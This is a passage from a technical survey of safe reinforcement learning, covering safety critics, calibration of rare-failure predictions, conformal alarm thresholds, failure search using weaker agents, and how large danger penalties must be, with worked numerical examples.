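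The threshold controlled how much risk the agents took. In a noisier version of the navigation problem, agents with a threshold of 0.05 consistently went round the lava, while agents with a threshold of 0.2 went between the pits. On the Minitaur, training the critic online, which kept its training data up to date, considerably raised the reward during fine-tuning. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to a less pessimistic critic.

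They also prove that the filtered policy's discounted probability of failure stays below ε, under assumptions that their experiments do not rely on. The critic must be exact, and the pre-training data must cover every state and action that comes up later. Any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above ε, which excludes small risks. Every non-failure state must also offer an action that can lead to another non-failure state. A car that can no longer avoid hitting a pedestrian has no such action, so the proof does not cover the irrecoverable states that make early warning necessary.

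### Overestimating danger on purpose

SQRL needs somewhere safe to fail first. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, drop the separate pre-training phase and try to limit failures from the beginning. Since underestimates are the dangerous errors, they train the critic to err in the other direction. The critic minimises

α (average D over recorded actions − average D over the current policy's actions) + ½ (average squared Bellman error)

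The squared error is the standard penalty for the gap between the estimate and its target. The term weighted by α raises the estimated danger of actions that the current policy favours and lowers the estimate for actions common in the data. If the policy behaves as it did when it collected the data, the two averages cancel.

For a critic that can set each action's score separately, minimising this expression gives

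D = target + α × (policy's probability of the action / its share of the data − 1)

Suppose that 60 per cent of the recorded actions in a state are braking and 40 per cent are driving on, while the current policy chooses each half the time. With α at 0.5, as in the experiments, the critic's danger estimate is 0.125 above its target for driving on and 0.083 below its target for braking. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is about 0.02 too high. The method therefore overestimates the danger of the policy as a whole but can still underestimate the danger of a particular action that is common in the data.

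To choose an action, the agent samples up to 100 times from its policy and takes the first action whose estimated danger is below a threshold. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − v), where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and v is the recent failure rate. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and v = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If v exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, so no action can pass and the agent always takes the one with the lowest estimate.

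Bharadhwaj and colleagues also keep each new policy close to the old one, and prove that with high probability its chance of failure in an episode is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · M / (1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is the amount of overestimation, δ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and M is the largest change, in any state, that the update makes to the average danger of the chosen action. More overestimation lowers the bound, and larger policy changes raise it.

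The bound is loose at the experiments' settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The last term is then about 1,400 times M, so an M of 0.001 pushes the bound above 1 unless overestimation offsets it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues can guarantee only that M is at most 2. At that value, Δ would have to exceed 28 to offset the last term, which is impossible because the critic's estimates cannot exceed 1. The formula helps explain why the design should work, but it does not guarantee a particular failure rate for these agents. A further theorem bounds the total number of failures. If χ shrinks at the right rate during training, quadrupling the number of training steps only doubles this bound.

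The experiments give better support. In five simulated tasks, the agents' only safety information was a yes-or-no signal of failure. Two tasks involved steering around traps, two involved pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it or leaving a marked area, and one involved walking on four legs. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. It also led to fewer failures than ordinary learning with a 10-point reward penalty for each failure. Two other approaches, a method that builds the safety limit into each policy update and an agent with an ensemble of 20 critics, also came close to zero failures eventually, but took longer.

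Even with χ set to zero, quite a few failures occurred early on because the critic was inaccurate until it had seen enough of them. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. In the car task, starting with 1,000 records labelled safe or unsafe reduced failures for every method, most of all for the conservative critic. Such labelled examples may be more useful than a stricter limit when even one catastrophe is too many.

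It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the overestimation itself. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found almost the same performance. That makes the method easy to tune, but if the amount of overestimation were decisive, one would expect a hundredfold change in α to affect performance more. They also note that if the critic overestimates danger far too much, no action passes the filter.

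### Ensembles and pessimism on unfamiliar actions

Many critics from 2025 and 2026 are *cost critics*, which predict the discounted sum of all future costs instead of the probability of a single failure. They can therefore account for harms that happen more than once in an episode. Cost critics have the same underestimation problem, and a common response is to train several critics, as Ju and colleagues did with their fear models, and combine their predictions into a cautious estimate.

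Guo and colleagues use the average prediction plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how far the predictions spread. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest prediction. If four critics predict 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.22, the average is 0.10, the average plus one standard deviation is 0.17, and the maximum is 0.22. With a limit of 0.15, the average alone would allow the action, while both of the more cautious methods would block it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) instead uses critics that predict several points in the range of possible costs, and guides exploration by the uncertainty of those predictions.

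Kwon and colleagues applied their ensemble to agents that adapt to a new task by consulting a record of their earlier episodes, without further training. Before the agent acts, a filter lowers the probability of any action whose highest predicted cost exceeds the episode's remaining cost budget. Over 100 test tasks with a simulated four-legged runner, the filter cut the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the average reward from 248 to 324. With a different simulated runner, it cut the cost by 81 per cent but also cut the reward by 39 per cent. These figures compare agents with and without the filter, so they do not isolate the benefit of using several critics.

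*BCPPO* (2026) uses disagreement between critics to make policy updates more cautious, and stresses that it measures how much the trained critics differ, not how random the outcomes are. If the robot falls from a certain spot half the time and the critics have plenty of data, they will all predict 0.5 and agree. They can also agree and be wrong, since critics trained on records without any falls may all give the ledge a danger near zero. This may be why the ensemble of 20 did worse than the conservative critic early in training, when failures in the data were scarcest.

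Tao and colleagues generate examples of unfamiliar actions to train their critics. They first train a generative network to produce pairs of states and actions like those in the data, then use it to generate pairs with safety scores and cost budgets outside the recorded range. If the network reproduces one of these pairs poorly when given it as input, they count the pair as unfamiliar. A classifier separately picks out generated pairs that look unsafe. They then train the cost critic to give both groups an average cost above a set level, and a reward critic to give them a low value. In a driving simulator, agents trained this way still stayed within the cost limit with only a quarter of the data, while agents that just imitated the safe recorded episodes exceeded it.

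## Getting reliable probabilities from a handful of failures

A fear model trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states can greatly overestimate danger. If only 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous, a state that scores 0.99 has about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. A short formula corrects the score, but checking the result is harder because five or ten failures are too few to show whether it is right.

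### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the delivery robot raises an alarm whenever its danger score passes a threshold. Five measures describe how good the scores are:

- *Recall* is the share of dangerous states that set off the alarm. The rest are misses.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe states that set off the alarm.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that come from dangerous states.
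- *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random dangerous state scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- *Calibration error* is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. The usual version sorts predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the two within each bin.

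Precision depends heavily on how common danger is. On a platform where 1 state in 10,000 is dangerous, an alarm with 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would have a precision of about 1 per cent. In a million states, the 100 dangerous ones would set off 99 alarms and the 999,900 safe ones would set off 9,999, so only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be true. Perfect recall would add only one true alarm. To make half the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1 in 10,000.

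Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, tried to cut false alarms in stages. One of their test cases was a simulated lunar lander, with 12,600 safe states in the training data for every dangerous one. They first trained a model to score dangerous states above safe ones, and discarded the states with low scores. They then trained a classifier on the harder states that remained. One branch of its network saw an even mix of the two classes and the other saw a random sample. Finally, they adjusted the classifier's last layers with Q-learning, using only episodes that contained a failure. The last column below applies their error rates to the 12,600-to-1 ratio:

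| After stage | Dangerous states caught | Safe states flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.27% | 4.98% | 630 |
| 2 | 99.13% | 1.59% | 200 |
| 3 | 99.18% | 0.94% | 120 |

The later stages cut false alarms by a factor of five at almost no cost in recall, but precision still ended below 1 per cent. On a two-legged walking robot, the final model caught 93 per cent of dangerous states and flagged 8 per cent of safe ones, which implies about 1,400 false alarms for each true one. (The AUROC of 0.72 given for the walker can't describe the same set of states, because those two rates imply at least 0.85. It may cover only the harder states left after the first stage.)

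Bai and colleagues measured detection, not calibration, despite their paper's title. Their last stage probably pushes scores upwards because it uses only failed episodes. Staged rebalancing can therefore improve the ranking, but its scores still need correcting before anyone treats them as probabilities.

### Correcting for the training mix

The correction is easiest to derive with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a state is dangerous equal the odds before looking at it, multiplied by how much more often such a state occurs among dangerous states than among safe ones. In a half-and-half training set the odds before looking are 1, so the classifier's output p gives the second factor directly, as p / (1 − p). In use, the odds before looking are π / (1 − π), where π is the true share of dangerous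 states. The corrected probability q therefore satisfies

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × π / (1 − π)

With p = 0.99 and π = 0.001, the right-hand side is 99 × 1/999, or about 0.099, which gives q ≈ 0.09. Other scores change just as much:

| Score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

If a share t of the states in the training set are dangerous, the designer also divides the right-hand side by t / (1 − t). Ju and colleagues used a mix that was 80 per cent unsafe for their walking robot. With that mix, a danger score of 0.99 would mean a probability of about 2.4 per cent, ignoring the lower weights they gave to earlier states. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes this kind of adjustment and credits Elkan with a formal derivation in 2001.

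The value of π has to match both the label and the current policy. If a robot falls once in 20,000 steps and the fear radius is 20, then 20 of those 20,000 states count as dangerous, so π is 1 in 1,000. If the robot learns to fall half as often, π halves, and the probability of danger for a score of 0.99 drops from 9 per cent to less than 5.

The formula also assumes that rebalancing changed only the proportions of dangerous and safe states, not what the examples in each group look like. SMOTE breaks this assumption because it creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that the correction did not carry over to SMOTE. A list of danger states collected by an early, clumsy policy could also break the assumption, because a skilled robot may fall in different ways.

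A safety critic doesn't need this correction if it trains on steps in the proportions in which they occurred. But if the designer samples steps that ended in a fall more often than others, the critic's estimates rise. At a spot where 10 per cent of steps end in a fall, sampling those steps twice as often raises the critic's estimate to 18 per cent.

### When the ranking is enough

The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every score, about −6.9 when π is 0.001, so it never changes which of two states scores higher. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) shows that, for this reason, uniformly adding examples of the rare class has no effect on AUROC. A robot that picks the least dangerous of ten candidate actions can use the raw scores, and so can a designer who sets an alarm threshold by counting how many past failures it would have caught.

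The correction matters when someone compares a score with a fixed probability or weighs it against a loss. Suppose a fall is as bad as losing 100 parcels, and stopping the robot loses one parcel. Stopping is worthwhile when the danger exceeds 1 per cent, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.91. A designer who treated raw scores as probabilities would stop the robot at a raw score of 0.01, where the actual danger is about 1 in 100,000.

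The correction also matters for danger penalties because it changes their relative sizes. Raw scores of 0.5 and 0.99 differ by a factor of two, but the corrected probabilities differ by a factor of 90.

### What a clean record can show

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so zero failures in n runs gives a 95 per cent upper bound on p of about 3/n. After 300 deliveries without a fall, the robot could still fall once in every 100. Showing that it falls less than once in 10,000 deliveries takes about 30,000 without a fall, all with the same policy and under the conditions the robot will face in use.

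Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company for which one at-fault crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Under the 3/n rule, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without such a crash to show that its car is worth deploying. They also studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training run, would still have had a 6.5 per cent chance of recording no falls.

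### Why five failures cannot check calibration

Suppose a danger model predicts a 1 per cent chance of a fall in each of 500 deliveries, and the robot falls five times. The 95 per cent interval for the true fall rate runs from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent, so a model that predicted 0.4 or 2 per cent would have passed the same test. A fear radius of 20 turns the five falls into 100 danger states, but these still provide only five independent pieces of evidence. If the designer then splits the five falls among ten bins, most bins hold one fall or none.

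The same uncertainty affects the correction, because π comes from the same few falls. With five falls in 100,000 steps and a radius of 20, the best estimate of π is 1 in 1,000, but π is uncertain enough that the corrected probability for a score of 0.99 could be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent.

Checking calibration takes a lot of data even when outcomes are common. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) ran simulations with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Detecting a calibration error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably. When the true probability of danger is 0.1 per cent, an error of 2 points is twenty times that probability.

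A low calibration error is also easy to get when danger is rare. If 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that gives every state a danger probability of zero has a calibration error of only 0.001, but it never raises an alarm. Calibration error is therefore of little use for judging predictions of rare danger unless recall or AUROC is reported with it.

### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration learns a function that converts a model's scores into probabilities, using examples that the model did not train on. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T. It is attractive when data is scarce because T is the only number to fit, but it can't replace the base-rate correction. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.5 for any T, even though it should fall to 0.001.

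A designer can use both adjustments by dividing the log-odds by T and then adding the constant for the base rate. The result depends heavily on T. A score of 0.99 becomes 9 per cent when T = 1 but 1 per cent when T = 2, and five failures are probably too few to show which value of T is right.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression to the scores, adjusting both a slope and a constant. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) examined its use on models trained after discarding most examples of the common class. They concluded that it may be appropriate if it would have worked on the same model trained on all the data. Otherwise, they recommended fitting a flexible curve to the log-odds. *Isotonic regression* is more flexible still, since it allows any function that never decreases.

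Liu compared some of these methods on five public datasets, using two kinds of model built from decision trees. Discarding common examples until the classes were even did the most harm. On the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training examples left. But Liu's control experiment also used a balanced training set, so it can't separate the effect of the small sample from that of the changed class balance.

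For models trained with SMOTE, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.025. Platt scaling also lowered AUROC by 0.019 compared with the same SMOTE model before recalibration, partly because recalibration used up 30 per cent of the training data. Liu reports a drop of 0.002, but that figure compares the recalibrated model with one trained without SMOTE.

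These results only weakly support recalibrating a danger model. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained after discarding data, which are the ones most like a fear model trained on half-and-half batches. Four of the five datasets had at most 3.2 common cases per rare one, and the fifth had only 34 rare cases. *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (2020) puts the minimum for recalibration at about 1,000 to 2,000 examples. If 1 in 1,000 states is dangerous in ordinary operation, a sample of that size would include one or two dangerous states.

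### Thresholds with a guaranteed miss rate

*Conformal prediction* sets an alarm threshold with a known limit on the miss rate, without estimating probabilities. Suppose the robot has five recorded falls that the model did not train on, and the highest scores before each fall were 0.31, 0.55, 0.62, 0.80 and 0.93. The designer sets the alarm to go off at 0.31 or above. If the next fall comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks lowest and the fall is missed is at most 1 in 6.

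With N failures, conformal prediction can guarantee a miss rate no lower than 1/(N + 1), so a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, present this as an efficient use of data, which it is for moderate limits. They tested the method on a driver warning system and a grasping robot, where it achieved the guaranteed miss rate with few false alarms.

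Holding failures back for calibration also leaves fewer to train on. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids this with a nearest-neighbour method that needs no separate calibration set. Using all 25 unsafe flights of a simulated quadcopter, the method can enforce a miss rate as low as 1 in 26. A random forest that must set aside ten unsafe examples can only reach 1 in 11.

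The guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of recorded failures. With five falls, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 45 per cent. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so even a model that assigns scores at random would satisfy it by raising the alarm most of the time.

Podolinsky and colleagues limit both misses and false alarms in their failure detector for robots. They test each candidate threshold against recorded successes and failures, and accept it only if both limits hold with 90 per cent confidence. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, so the designer at least learns that the data can't support the requested limits.

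They ran this 14 times on simulated tasks, using 92 to 120 recorded failures to set the threshold each time. A threshold had to limit false alarms to 20 per cent of successful episodes and catch at least 35 per cent of failures in time. One passed in seven of the 14 runs, and in all seven it met both requirements on new episodes of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in five of these runs and the detection target in four. When they lowered the false-alarm limit to 10 per cent, no run could support even a modest detection target.

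The two limits also give a minimum precision:

precision ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

where β is the guaranteed recall, α is the limit on false alarms and π is now the share of episodes that fail. For the limits of 35 and 20 per cent, Podolinsky and colleagues report a minimum of 71 per cent. This is so high because more than half of their episodes failed. If 1 episode in 1,000 failed, the same limits would guarantee a precision of only 0.2 per cent.

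Their detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong destination. On one benchmark, even after they merged the rarest types, the smallest groups had only 6 to 16 cases, so they left that benchmark out of the accuracy results. With six cases, one mistake changes the accuracy by 17 percentage points, and a detector that classified all six correctly could still have a true accuracy of 61 per cent.

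### Borrowing failures from weaker agents

No adjustment to the scores makes up for missing failures, so the remaining option is to find more. People can label dangerous situations before an accident happens, and Saunders and colleagues trained their blocking program on such labels. Uesato and colleagues used failures from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often and whose records are already available from training.

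They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack. The network also received how far the agent's training had progressed and, where relevant, how much random exploration the agent was using. It can therefore learn from weaker versions of the agent which starts are difficult, and rank starts for the finished agent. For the humanoid, whose failures were especially rare by the end of training, they used a model that compares each start with the 32 most similar ones on record. When nothing similar is on record, its prediction moves towards 0.5 instead of zero.

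To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted danger, and repeated this until it failed. They also used the predictor to estimate the overall failure rate. The first two rows below are medians over five agents, and the last two give the episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence:

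| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, finding a failure took six minutes instead of 77 hours, after 70 minutes of training the predictor. A simpler method, replaying the starts that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes. It never found a failure for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those starts.

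Testing mostly difficult starts would normally exaggerate the failure rate, so Uesato and colleagues weight each failure to correct for this. They accept a random start with probability √f, where f is its predicted danger, and weight any failure from it by the average of √f over ordinary starts, divided by that start's own √f. Suppose 1 per cent of starts are icy, with a predicted danger of 0.04, and the rest have a predicted danger of 0.0001. Icy starts then make up 17 per cent of the tests. Each failure on ice counts as 0.06 of a failure, and each failure elsewhere as 1.19.

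The weighted estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are badly calibrated, as long as no start that can fail has a predicted danger of zero. If every prediction is ten times too high, the error cancels out. This makes the method well suited to rare failures, because the predictor only has to learn which starts are relatively dangerous. The designer can also use the estimated failure rate to get the π for the base-rate correction, after converting failures per episode into dangerous states per step.

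The approach also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed under random testing, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the latest version was not always the safest.

The main assumption is that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may score the relevant starting conditions too low, and a limited test will then tend to underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone. The agent also needs somewhere to fail safely, since measuring the humanoid's failure rate still took 15,000 episodes. The predictor scores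 only starting conditions, so it can't filter actions during an episode.

### Combining several models

Averaging models can improve calibration when the errors come from noise. In Liu's experiments, a random forest, which averages many separately trained decision trees, had a calibration error of 0.062 with five trees and 0.024 with 300. But adding trees to gradient boosting, which trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, raised the calibration error from 0.061 to 0.125.

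*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows Kwon and colleagues in using the most pessimistic prediction instead of the average. Its method, FOCAL, learns entirely from recorded data and trains two *hazard critics*, which each predict the worst future violation after an action. A prediction of zero or below counts as safe. The agent generates 16 candidate actions and, among those that count as safe, takes the one with the highest expected reward.

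Keswani and colleagues then compared the critics' verdicts on the chosen actions with what happened later in the episode. The last column follows from their error rates:

| Task | Unsafe steps judged safe | Safe steps judged unsafe | Share of all steps that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone running | 25.7% | 32.4% | 13% |
| Car circling | 12.5% | 21.9% | 16% |
| Four-legged robot circling | 22.1% | 31.2% | 26% |

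The critics passed between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe steps, even though violations were common. These figures probably overstate the critics' errors, because a step counts as unsafe if any violation follows, even one caused by a later mistake. Choosing among actions that the critics passed also favours those whose danger they underestimated, though errors on chosen actions are the ones that matter for a filter. It isn't clear how much taking the higher of two predictions helped, because there was no comparison with a single critic.

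On two other tasks, the agents committed no violations in 20,000 steps, so the miss rate could not be measured. Those steps amount to only about 20 episodes on each task, so the true violation rate could still be as high as 14 per cent of episodes.

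## Setting the danger penalty and what it does to the optimal policy

Once the danger estimate is usable, the designer has to choose λ, the weight of the danger penalty. If λ is too small, the agent can still gain by taking risks, as it seems to have done in Seaquest. If λ is too large, the agent may learn slowly or stay away from useful states. Several theorems give a penalty that is large enough, and most depend on how much reward the agent can still collect once a catastrophe is unavoidable.

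### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds rewards to guide an agent while it learns, and it can backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for heading towards a goal but did not punish it for heading away. The agent learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because each lap earned more reward.

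Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total, so the best policy stays the best.

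Suppose the delivery robot's danger score F is 0.4 on the approach to the ledge and 0 in the middle of the platform, and the designer sets Φ to −10F. With γ = 0.99, driving onto the approach reduces the robot's reward by 3.96. Driving back on the next step adds 4, which is worth 3.96 after discounting. If the robot stays on the approach instead, it receives 0.04 per step, and the discounted total over an unlimited stay is also 3.96.

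The robot gets the same amount back if it falls. If the oil has a score of 0.9 and the fallen state has a potential of zero, falling adds 9 to the robot's reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) points out that this kind of shaping can't give good and bad endings different potentials. A danger model would normally score the fallen state at 1, so the designer has to set that state's potential to zero by hand, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises for any learned potential. Otherwise, the shaping amounts to a one-time penalty of about 10 for falling, which can change the best policy.

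Potential-based shaping therefore suits a designer whose reward already penalizes falls enough and who only wants the agent to learn about them sooner. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with a lookup table makes the same updates if the designer instead adds the potentials to its starting Q-values. Danger potentials are negative, so they lower those values, and Wiewiora warns that starting Q-values too low can make an agent exponentially slow to find a goal.

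Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), even some kinds of extra knowledge do not provide that guarantee.

### What a danger penalty changes

Danger penalties add up, and the robot does not recover them by retreating. With λ = 10, one step on the approach subtracts 4 from its total reward and ten steps subtract 40, whether or not it drives back. This is deliberate, because the penalty is meant to change the optimal policy. If the original reward penalizes a fall too lightly, its optimal policy takes too many risks, and potential-based shaping would preserve that policy.

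The side effect is that the penalty charges for time spent near danger. Suppose the robot has to pass a stretch of platform beside the ledge to deliver a parcel worth 1. The fear model's raw scores are high there because the robot often fell from it early in training. With λ = 0.1, and ignoring discounting, the options are:

| Route | Steps | Score per step | Total penalty | Actual chance of a fall |
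|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly past the ledge | 20 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| Quickly past the ledge | 8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1% |
| Long way round | 60 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |

The robot would rush past the ledge rather than pass slowly, although rushing is ten times as dangerous. It takes the long way round if the extra time reduces its reward by less than the 0.2 penalty it avoids.

Accurate probabilities would remove much of this problem. With a fear radius of 20, each fall adds 20 states to the danger list. If the scores were correct for the robot's current policy, their total over a crossing would average 20 times the robot's chance of falling, however long the crossing took. That total would be about 0.02 for the slow crossing and 0.2 for the fast one. But scores learned from a clumsy robot's falls are too high for a careful robot.

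The intrinsic fear method can even penalize an agent more for lingering near danger than for falling. A fall incurs a penalty of λ once, while three steps at a danger score of 0.4 incur a total of 1.2λ. The main deterrent to falling is then the loss of future reward.

### How much reward the penalty can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty costs little if the original best policy rarely enters danger. Let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let π* be the best policy for the original reward and π̃ the best policy once the penalty applies. If π* spends at most a share ε of its time in flagged states, then

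η(π̃) ≥ η(π*) − λε

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the agent keeps following π* after the designer adds the penalty, it loses at most λε per step, because the danger score is never above 1 and applies only in flagged states.
2. π̃ is the best policy under the penalised reward, so it earns at least as much there as π* does.
3. Removing the penalty can only raise what π̃ earns.

The same reasoning shows that π̃ spends no more time in danger than π* if flagged states score exactly 1 and all others score 0. No policy earns more original reward than π*, so a policy that spent more time in danger would earn less penalised reward than π*.

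The guarantee is weak when λ is large. In the hill game, λ was 40 and rewards lay between 0 and 1. Once π* spends 2.5 per cent of its time in flagged states, the bound allows a loss of 1 per step, which is the maximum reward. π* probably exceeds that rate in the hill game, because the reward rises all the way to the edge. With a discount of 0.99, a rough calculation puts the best turning point four or five moves from the top, at the border of the danger zone. The agents with intrinsic fear still did well in this game, but the bound is too loose to account for that.

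False alarms weaken the guarantee further. The proof also works if ε is the average danger score that π* receives, so a score of 0.02 in every state would allow a loss of 0.8 per step.

Lipton and colleagues' second theorem covers errors in the fear model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss from using a learned model instead of a perfect one is at most a constant times

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (VC + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan)

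N is the number of training examples, and VC is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifier is. γ_plan is the discount the agent uses for learning, which can be lower than the true discount γ. When γ_plan equals γ, the second term disappears and the loss shrinks towards zero as N grows.

Lowering γ_plan from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the first term by a factor of ten, but the second term becomes 0.9, almost the whole reward. The proof also uses a constant factor of 3,200, so with λ = 40 and a VC dimension of 1,000, the agent would need at least 128 million examples before the bound was informative. The examples should also be independent, but danger states from the same fall are not.

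The paper's appendix shows a more basic weakness. The fear model learns from the states the agent visits now, but updating the model changes the policy, and the new policy visits different states. Lipton and colleagues add a term to the bound for this shift, which grows with λ and does not shrink as N grows. With λ = 40, the bound is uninformative once visit frequencies change by a total of 0.025 between updates. The theorem is therefore most informative late in training, when the policy has settled.

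### How large a penalty is enough

Both theorems limit how much the penalty can reduce performance, but neither shows that it prevents catastrophes. Thomas and colleagues apply a penalty of C at every step after a catastrophe. To address whether this prevents catastrophes, they compare the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one.

An unsafe action leads to a catastrophe within H steps. At best, the agent collects the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then pays C forever, which is worth

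[r_max (1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid catastrophe forever. At worst it receives the lowest reward, r_min, on every step, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is always better if the second value is higher than the first, and solving for C gives the formula from the first section:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the minimum penalties are:

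| Longest gap before the catastrophe (H) | C per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | 15,100 |

In the first row, a penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps late is worth 9.6 after discounting, which equals the most reward the agent can collect in those ten steps. If ordinary rewards run from −1 to 1 instead, the ten-step penalty rises from 10.6 to 121.

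A good danger model greatly reduces the penalty needed. Suppose it scores every irrecoverable state at 1 and every safe state at 0, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then a λ just above 1 is enough, however long the gap between the point of no return and the catastrophe. Each step past that point earns at most 1 in reward and incurs a penalty of more than 1, while an agent that stays safe never has a negative total.

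This advantage disappears if safe states also score too high. Suppose they score f on average and the gap is ten steps. In the worst case, staying safe earns nothing and costs λf per step forever, while the unsafe route costs λ − 1 per step for ten steps and then the episode ends. Staying safe is better only if

λf < (λ − 1)(1 − γ¹⁰)

When f is 0.096 or more, no λ satisfies this. Raising λ can't make up for a model that raises too many false alarms.

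*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) derives a sufficient λ for a penalty based on a safety critic. The proof assumes that the critic gives any irrecoverable state a danger score of at least γ_safe^H. With a safety discount γ_safe of 0.7 and a gap H of ten steps between that state and failure, this minimum is only 0.028, so the score can be very low even when failure is unavoidable.

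Thomas and colleagues' main result assumes that outcomes are deterministic. They sketch an extension to random outcomes, in which a safe action carries a risk below p and any other action leads to a catastrophe within H steps with probability at least q. Their condition for a sufficient penalty requires qγ^H to be greater than p. But they also remark that q can't exceed p, and if so, no penalty meets the condition. The extension works only if there is a gap between the risks of the two kinds of action. For example, if safe actions carry a risk below 1 per cent and all others lead to a catastrophe within ten steps at least half the time, the single penalty has to exceed 124, compared with 10.6 when outcomes are deterministic.

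### Testing the penalty with imagined failures

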